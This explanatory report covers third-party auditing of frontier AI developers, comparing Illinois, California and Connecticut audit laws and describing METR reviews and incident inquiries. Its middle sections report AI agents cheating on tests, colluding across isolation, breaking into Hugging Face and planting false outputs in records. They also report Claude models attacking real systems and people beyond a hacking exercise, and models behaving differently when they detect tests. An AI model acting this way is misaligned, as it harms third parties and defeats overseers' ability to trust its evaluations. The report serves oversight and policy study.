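The table compares the four laws that do more than order a study. The Illinois column is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which was filed ten days before the legislature finished the bill. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the enacted law has the same revenue threshold, fines and audit date. The other columns are based on the enacted texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and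 the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Connecticut HB 5222, section 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Auditors that want the state to designate them as independent verification organisations (IVOs) | Anyone who audits the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law | Up to five IVOs, and developers that volunteer |
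| Standard applied | The Act's duties, including the developer's own safety framework | Methods each IVO proposes, under criteria the state has yet to write | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | Risk levels and targets that each IVO proposes |
| Access | All materials the auditor reasonably needs | No right of access | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps | No right of access |
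| Independence | No financial interest in each other; fee cannot depend on the result | Same rule on fees; client must not control the IVO | No auditing of one's own work; 12-month gap for a client's former staff | IVO submits its own policy |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | IVO reports yearly to the state | State publishes details of auditors, not their findings | Participation must be transparent to the public |
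| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Loss of designation | Removal from the register | Loss of approval |
| Start | Audits from 1 January 2028 | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 |

Illinois, California and Connecticut have each adopted a different part of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. Illinois requires developers to buy an audit but does not license the auditors. California will designate auditors, though no one is required to hire them. Connecticut will approve verifiers and measure their results against targets that the verifiers themselves propose, and participation is voluntary for developers.

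Virginia may also license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend licensing legislation, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

### How an Illinois audit works

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require audits. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the May amendment, the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. But no state body approves the choice, and the developer does not have to change auditors periodically, so the auditor still has the usual incentive to be lenient.

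The auditor may see any materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits make sense for a document that would help someone steal model weights, but they make it harder for an auditor to support a critical finding months later. The clause grants access to "materials" without mentioning the model itself, so an auditor that wants to run its own tests may have to argue that they are reasonably necessary.

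The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, the developer's internal controls and the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The public will still learn more than it does from SOC 2 reports, which are usually confidential. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The amendment exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, but gives officials no clear right to demand one.

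The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer skips the audit, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own safety framework. The amendment does not list a poor audit result as a violation, and a critical report does not stop the developer from selling its model. The maximum first fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. It is a far smaller share for the largest developers, so embarrassment may deter them more than the fine does.

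Audits also happen once a year, and a developer may release several models between them. Before or at each release, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, but no auditor has to check these summaries first. The developer must also report any critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning of it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports could reveal a problem long before the next audit.

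### Checking developers against their own promises

The Illinois audit centres on a developer's safety framework, a requirement that originated in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California and New York rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks, while Illinois adds an outside check. Apart from the audit, the three laws have nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

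The Illinois amendment defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its model weights. The amendment sets no limit for any of these topics, so the developer decides what counts as too dangerous.

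Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that solves more than 20% of a set of virology problems, while its competitor promises only to take such results into account. If each releases a model that solves 30%, the first developer has broken its framework and can be fined, while the second has probably complied. The audit can therefore put a developer that makes a precise promise at a disadvantage to one that makes a vague promise, even though their models are equally dangerous.

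Illinois limits this problem in two ways. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it cannot drop a commitment without disclosing the change. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. If standards bodies eventually agree on specific limits, auditors will have firmer criteria than those each company chooses for itself.

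Auditors have few standards to audit against at present. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, describes the 2023 risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the only generally recognised one. This leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, but neither document limits what a model may do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also has developers write their own safety frameworks.

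There is a reasonable case for starting this way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by letting companies design their own precautions and requiring them to disclose the evidence, which later laws can draw on. If a legislature had written a specific virology test into law in 2025, that test might already be obsolete.

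Ziosi and her co-authors consider SB 53 insufficient. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate AI, ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify decisions the state must make early, such as which companies to cover, how to sort incident reports and how detailed the safety frameworks should be. The level of detail matters most for audits, because an auditor can check a numerical limit but can hardly verify a promise to be careful. One of the co-authors has since joined Anthropic and an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI, both companies covered by the law.

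### Verifiers in California and Connecticut

California's SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to set application requirements for independent verification organizations (IVOs), criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them by 1 January 2028. The state does not have to approve any IVOs by then. Applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

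Under an earlier version of SB 813, a state commission would have written minimum standards based on legal requirements and advanced standards based on emerging best practice, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed the commission. They also changed the definition of an audit, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A draft had defined an audit as checking whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security, but the enacted definition covers the internal controls and processes needed to comply with state law. This moved the audit from something close to a product test towards the kind of check that ISO/IEC 42001 auditors make.

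AB 1405 uses the same definition and, from 2029, bars anyone from offering or conducting such an audit without registering. Registration does not establish that an auditor is competent. Auditors submit their certifications, procedures and the standards they use, and the state publishes these with a notice that it does not endorse them. The public can report misconduct, which may lead to an auditor's removal.

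AB 1405 requires auditors to list in each report anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any important gaps in evidence or access. This may be its most useful provision. If a developer refused to let an auditor test its model, the auditor would have to report the refusal. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require the developer to publish it.

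The legislature also relaxed one of the independence rules. A draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead. This avoids duplication, but those rules were developed for financial audits, where the auditor usually understands the subject at least as well as the client does.

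Connecticut's pilot comes closest to the idea of regulatory markets. Each applicant lists the harms it wants to prevent, defines an acceptable level of each risk, and proposes measurable targets and the data behind them. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five applicants as verifiers. It can withdraw approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm that the verifier claimed to address and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the verifier's methods.

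The pilot also handles changes better than a yearly audit does, because a verifier must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, intended use or setting. If the hiring company offered its verified software for a new profession, for example, that should trigger another assessment.

The state will have difficulty judging from the pilot which verifiers are good. It must complete its evaluation by the end of 2028, 15 months after the pilot begins. Suppose a poor verifier has four clients, each with a 5% chance per year of causing a serious accident. Over 15 months, that amounts to five client-years, so the chance of no accident is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and the verifier would most likely appear to have a perfect record. More common harms, such as small leaks of personal data, would provide more evidence in that time. The department also has to run the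 pilot within its existing budget.

### Legal protection in exchange for verification

Voluntary schemes need to offer developers a reason to join. The first version of SB 813 offered protection from lawsuits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The attorney general would have designated private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer and companies that used it would have had a complete defence, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

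Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies. They said independent experts could update safety standards faster and companies would gain legal clarity. The argument has some merit, because lawsuits begin only after somebody has been hurt, and an injured person may struggle to show which precaution the developer neglected. A certifier with access to the model could require that precaution beforehand. Liability is also a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed a company's assets.

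These are arguments for checking models in advance, but they do not show that injured people should give up their claims. The Judiciary Committee warned that immunity would remove a company's reason to do more than its certifier demanded. Suppose a $2 million test would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. A developer that pays for its accidents would save $4 million in expected accident costs, so it should run the test. A developer with a complete defence would save nothing, so it would probably run the test only if its certifier required it.

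The committee was also concerned about companies that use certified models. A fleet operator could notice that its driverless cars had serious safety problems, keep them on the road and escape liability for a pedestrian's death. It would also have a reason not to investigate, since knowing more might make its conduct look intentional. Certifiers might compete for clients by lowering their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of bodies would qualify.

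Industry groups opposed the bill too, for different reasons. TechNet wanted California to build on established standards bodies such as ISO and worried that the new certifiers would exclude industry expertise. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and doubted that the attorney general's office had enough technical knowledge.

The Consumer Attorneys of California made the most persuasive argument against the shield. Courts can already consider whether a defendant followed good safety standards, so a company certified under strong standards can use them to argue that it took reasonable care. The shield would therefore matter most where the standards were too weak to persuade a court, which is also where injured people would most need to sue.

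McNerney first agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which a claimant could overcome with contrary evidence. Later versions dropped the presumption too. Under the enacted law, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm, which is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had described as existing practice.

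Connecticut settled on a narrower rule, which lets a company present its verification as evidence when a private claimant sues over injury or property damage, but only for risks that the verification covered. The company cannot cite the verification in its defence if the state brings the case. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), a company also loses the right to use the evidence if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. Verification would not help the hiring company against a discrimination claim, which usually involves neither injury nor property damage.

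Both compromises protect injured people better than the original bill would have, but they leave developers with little reason to volunteer. The Judiciary Committee suggested that customers and government buyers might reward certified companies with their trust. If that reward is small, the schemes may mainly attract companies that were already careful, which would make the schemes' results as hard to interpret as the Cyber Essentials insurance figures.

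### Federal testing and licensing

A strong federal law could replace parts of the state systems. The Illinois amendment lets developers follow federal rules instead of the state's, but only if those rules are at least as strict on incident reporting and independent audits. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the common features of the state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

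The federal government has so far acted without a statute. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6 after a government request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

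Export controls let the federal government take a model off the market at once, which no state auditor can do. But according to The Information, the administration was still declining in early November to release information about its testing arrangement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a model must do to pass or whether officials apply the same test to every company. Illinois will let the public read part of each audit report, though the audit cannot stop a model's release.

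Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government explicit power to block dangerous models, as Transformer explains in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and leave stronger state laws in force. None had become law by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so it could leave the same gap as the state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as makers of high-risk medical devices must.

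The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, differs most from the state schemes. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, avoiding the problem of developers choosing their own auditors. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, whereas the first version of SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from many such claims. Most of the Act's measures would take effect after 18 months.

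## What audits of frontier AI developers can establish

Frontier developers have already begun to invite outsiders to examine their models, documents and incident records, although Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. These examinations produce reports rather than certificates, and they have exposed weaknesses that the companies had missed or played down in their own reports. But auditors have struggled to draw firm conclusions from a model's good behavior in tests, especially when the model may be able to tell that it is being tested.

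### Four levels of assurance

When an auditor finds nothing wrong, the developer may have been careful or the auditor may have seen too little. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell the difference. As in Common Criteria, a higher level means a more thorough examination, not a safer product, so an auditor at the top level could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. The table summarises the levels, with rough cost estimates from the same paper.

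| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
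| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some access to model internals, safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
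| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests but relies mostly on what the company says for other information. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests to confirm that they took place as described, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor may look into anything, and someone other than the developer has to pay.

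The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge its developer. A company runs many models at once, and an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions may be more dangerous than the one on sale. If the developer connects a chatbot to a new tool after the audit, the chatbot may also be able to do things the auditor never tested, even though the model is the same.

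To rule out deception, auditors need evidence that the developer cannot easily forge. One source is compute accounting, which compares the computing power a developer has with records of how it was used. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second. If its records left 8% of a year's computing time unexplained, the developer could have used that time to train a secret model with just over 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Illinois law. The auditor would have to account for nearly all the computing time and establish that the records were genuine and that the developer had no other chips.

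AAL-4 addresses this with logs that reveal tampering, hardware that can prove what software it ran, unannounced inspections, and several audit teams that do not rely on one another. Staff who disclosed hidden computing power could earn a reward. AAL-4 draws partly on arms control. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits might one day verify compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

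In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the highest level auditors had reached, and noted that most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. It recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and said it could become feasible by mid-year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Some co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and may gain from greater demand for audits, but they are candid about what each level would miss.

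### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out one of the first audits that the paper placed at AAL-1. METR uses non-public material to review Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. The main disagreement was that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the evidence of its good behaviour. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. METR also published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

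Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long argument about misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Like the safety case for a driverless car, the argument has a broad conclusion that depends on narrower claims, in this case eight. Anthropic claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would cause little expected harm, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved only in certain situations.

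To support the claim about unnoticed misalignment, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Several arguments give more assurance than one only if they can fail separately. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong and fail for unrelated reasons, both are wrong 1% of the time, but if a single cause undermines both, the figure could be as high as 10%. For example, a model that recognised tests could hide both its abilities and its aims, and Anthropic lists undetected test awareness among the report's limitations.

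In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

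Limited capability is a temporary reason for reassurance, and it is getting harder for auditors to confirm. Before Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 three months later depended mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) added a few of its own tests over ten working days, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

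The August review had even narrower access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. The redactions in the public risk report mattered more, because the withheld examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

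METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is much better than omitting it silently, but outsiders still cannot check the reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another auditor might have read it differently.

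In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. It is unclear whether the review prompted this statement, but the disagreement was already public.

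### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

Outsiders have also investigated an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible. Many agents looked for ways to cheat, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour.

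According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking more for information about how OpenAI's test was scored than for the answers.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, but they used about $400,000 of free credits to analyse the records with OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An entire AAL-1 audit might cost roughly the same amount. The credits were less of a conflict of interest than a fee of that size, because the investigators could not keep them, but OpenAI was still supplying both the evidence and the tool used to analyse it. The investigators needed AI because there were over a thousand transcripts, most extremely long, though they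 warned that its judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. Sol had also taken part in the incident, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it.

The agreement with OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for, and to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, all subjects that a regulator would probably have started with. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

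Within these limits, OpenAI shared more as the work went on. For the first two visits it supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set. They discovered only then that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. To check for gaps, they chose 100 messages at random and looked for a record of the action behind each one. By the zero-failure bound, even a perfect result would have been consistent with about 3% of the messages having no matching record.

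The agents had planted false outputs in at least 96 transcripts. The cases that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Auditors in other industries also have to consider forged records, but they normally suspect the company's staff, whereas here the product under investigation had altered some of the evidence.

OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning to thirty. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges in a footnote that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. An auditor who needs a developer's invitation has a reason to be tactful even if the developer isn't paying it, whereas government investigators of a plane crash do not need the airline's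 permission.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. Investigators would try to determine what motives lay behind the behaviour and how training produced them. The Hugging Face inquiry examined the agents' reasoning but not their training.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

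Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety for a frontier model than for a medical scanner or a driverless car, because a frontier model can detect signs that a situation is artificial and act differently, even if nobody designed it to. Software that detects blood clots in scans normally gives the same answer to the same scan whether a regulator or a hospital submits it.

The zero-failure bound assumes that a system fails as often in tests as in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks that it does not detect as tests, and never in those that it does. If it detected none of the tests, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 without misbehaving, so a clean record would be good evidence. If it detected 95% of them, the chance would be about 86% (0.9995³⁰⁰). The auditor would see the same clean record in both cases. About 6,000 tests would restore the original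 level of confidence, but the auditor would have to know how many of them the model had failed to detect.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem after an incident with Claude Mythos 5. AISI had given the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case, in which the model pressed a real software developer to approve harmful code.

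AISI then replayed the scenario with several models and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said that attacking would be harmful when asked separately. An auditor who relied on asking the model about its values would have learned little about how it behaved.

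Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Both explanations fit the test results, but they imply very different behavior in use.

Researchers could compare runs where a model mentions being tested with runs where it does not. If it attacked equally rarely in both, training would be a more likely explanation for the low rate. But a model may suspect a test without writing this down, and the scenarios that raise suspicion may differ from the others in ways that also affect behaviour. Records of real use would be better evidence, but they become available only after people have started to rely on the model.

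Models can mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that behaves well only when it believes the stakes are real is therefore dangerous whenever it makes this mistake.

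A good result is much less informative than a bad one unless the auditor has reason to think the model believed the situation was real. A bad result is informative either way, since a model that attacks real people has done so whatever it believed at the time.

### Auditors inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not its competitors follow.

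Permanent access could solve some problems with the earlier reviews. An embedded auditor can follow a training run as it happens, ask the engineers how they really make decisions, and notice a new internal model without waiting for the company to mention it. Yearly audits like those Illinois will require could miss all of this.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have desks and equipment at the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish, though it can require them to redact some sensitive information. The access goes beyond AAL-1 towards AAL-2, but an AAL-2 audit would take months.

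Gyges had argued a month earlier that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it was not independent, had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest. The comparison with banks also has a weakness, because a bank cannot make its supervisors leave.

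To address the concern about independence, Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR's policy of refusing payment removes the incentive measured in experiments on auditor pay, but METR still depends on developers for continued access. Anthropic also argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In its view, outsiders who see this information and publish reasoned conclusions can narrow the gap between what the company and the public know.

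METR's November reports give each side some support. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, METR publicly questioned whether the company had recognised that its models might have crossed a warning threshold, which a captured auditor would have been unlikely to do. But Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement, which critics doubt is independent.

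The objection about staffing is harder to answer. When Anthropic searched its records for further break-ins, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review by Claude. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would need 42 years to read them all. Embedded auditors will have to use AI to select most of what they read. If they use the developer's own model for this, they will be relying on the product they are auditing.

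Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection. Cotra was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. She considers verification and auditing valuable but worries that discussion of them has moved faster than the science. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor can confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned to game them in training.

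Cotra wants the evidence to be open so that safety standards do not have to rest on private judgement. Even reasonable redactions conflict with this aim. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that auditors' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The government evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act would not depend on a company's goodwill for access, but they would still lack repeatable tests.

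### What auditors can check today

Auditors can most reliably check whether a developer kept a specific commitment. If a company's safety framework requires certain tests and a senior manager's approval before each release, an auditor with AAL-2 access can repeat some of the tests, read the record of the decision and interview the people who made it. The auditor can then report whether the company followed its procedure, although the procedure itself may be inadequate.

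Security controls are also fairly easy to examine. An auditor can find out who has access to a model's weights, look for copies on poorly protected research computers, and hire specialists to attempt a break-in. A successful break-in would reveal a specific weakness for the company to fix, though a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the controls work.

A developer's incident records can improve simply because an outsider asks for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three of its four break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found the fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The request exposed a gap before METR read the files, but METR still depended on Anthropic to search its own records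 properly.

These findings can quickly go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions change. A yearly or half-yearly review may be enough for management and safety culture, while a new release or a serious incident should each prompt a separate review. Settings that change from day to day need automatic monitoring.

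Auditors cannot yet establish the upper limit of a frontier model's capabilities, or whether it has harmful aims that their tests fail to reveal. Better access would help with both, but researchers also need better methods. Auditors also cannot yet rule out a secret training run. Doing so would require at least the compute accounting of AAL-3. These gaps will matter more as models improve, because METR's main reason for calling the risk low was that the models' capabilities were limited. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, auditors will need good evidence about its aims, or about safeguards that would hold even if those aims were harmful.

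## Two certified products that failed

Assessors have certified breast implants and airliners for decades. When one certified implant and one certified airliner failed, courts and official investigators obtained internal records that the public rarely sees. These records show what the assessors checked and what they missed. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) spent years filling implants with an unapproved gel while its certifier kept renewing its certificates. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people, although Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had followed the official certification process.

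### How PIP passed its audits

PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, the type of assessor that the AI Act also uses. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, records in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) that TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, so a notified body also had to examine their design. PIP submitted its design file on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland certified the design 19 days later.

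The file specified a silicone gel from the American supplier Nusil. Criminal investigators later established that PIP had begun using a different gel in October 2002, so the fraud was already under way when TÜV Rheinland certified the design.

The EU's 1993 directive on medical devices required the notified body to inspect PIP's factory, examine the design file and return periodically to check that PIP was following its approved procedures. The directive allowed surprise visits and product tests but did not require them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* records that TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never ordered an inspection of the implants.

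These announcements gave PIP's staff time to hide the unapproved gel. The company also deleted records of that gel from its purchasing database, but it did not falsify the entries for Nusil's gel. Purchases of Nusil's gel fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 of the certified implants. Assuming 300 grams of gel in each, those implants would have contained six tonnes.

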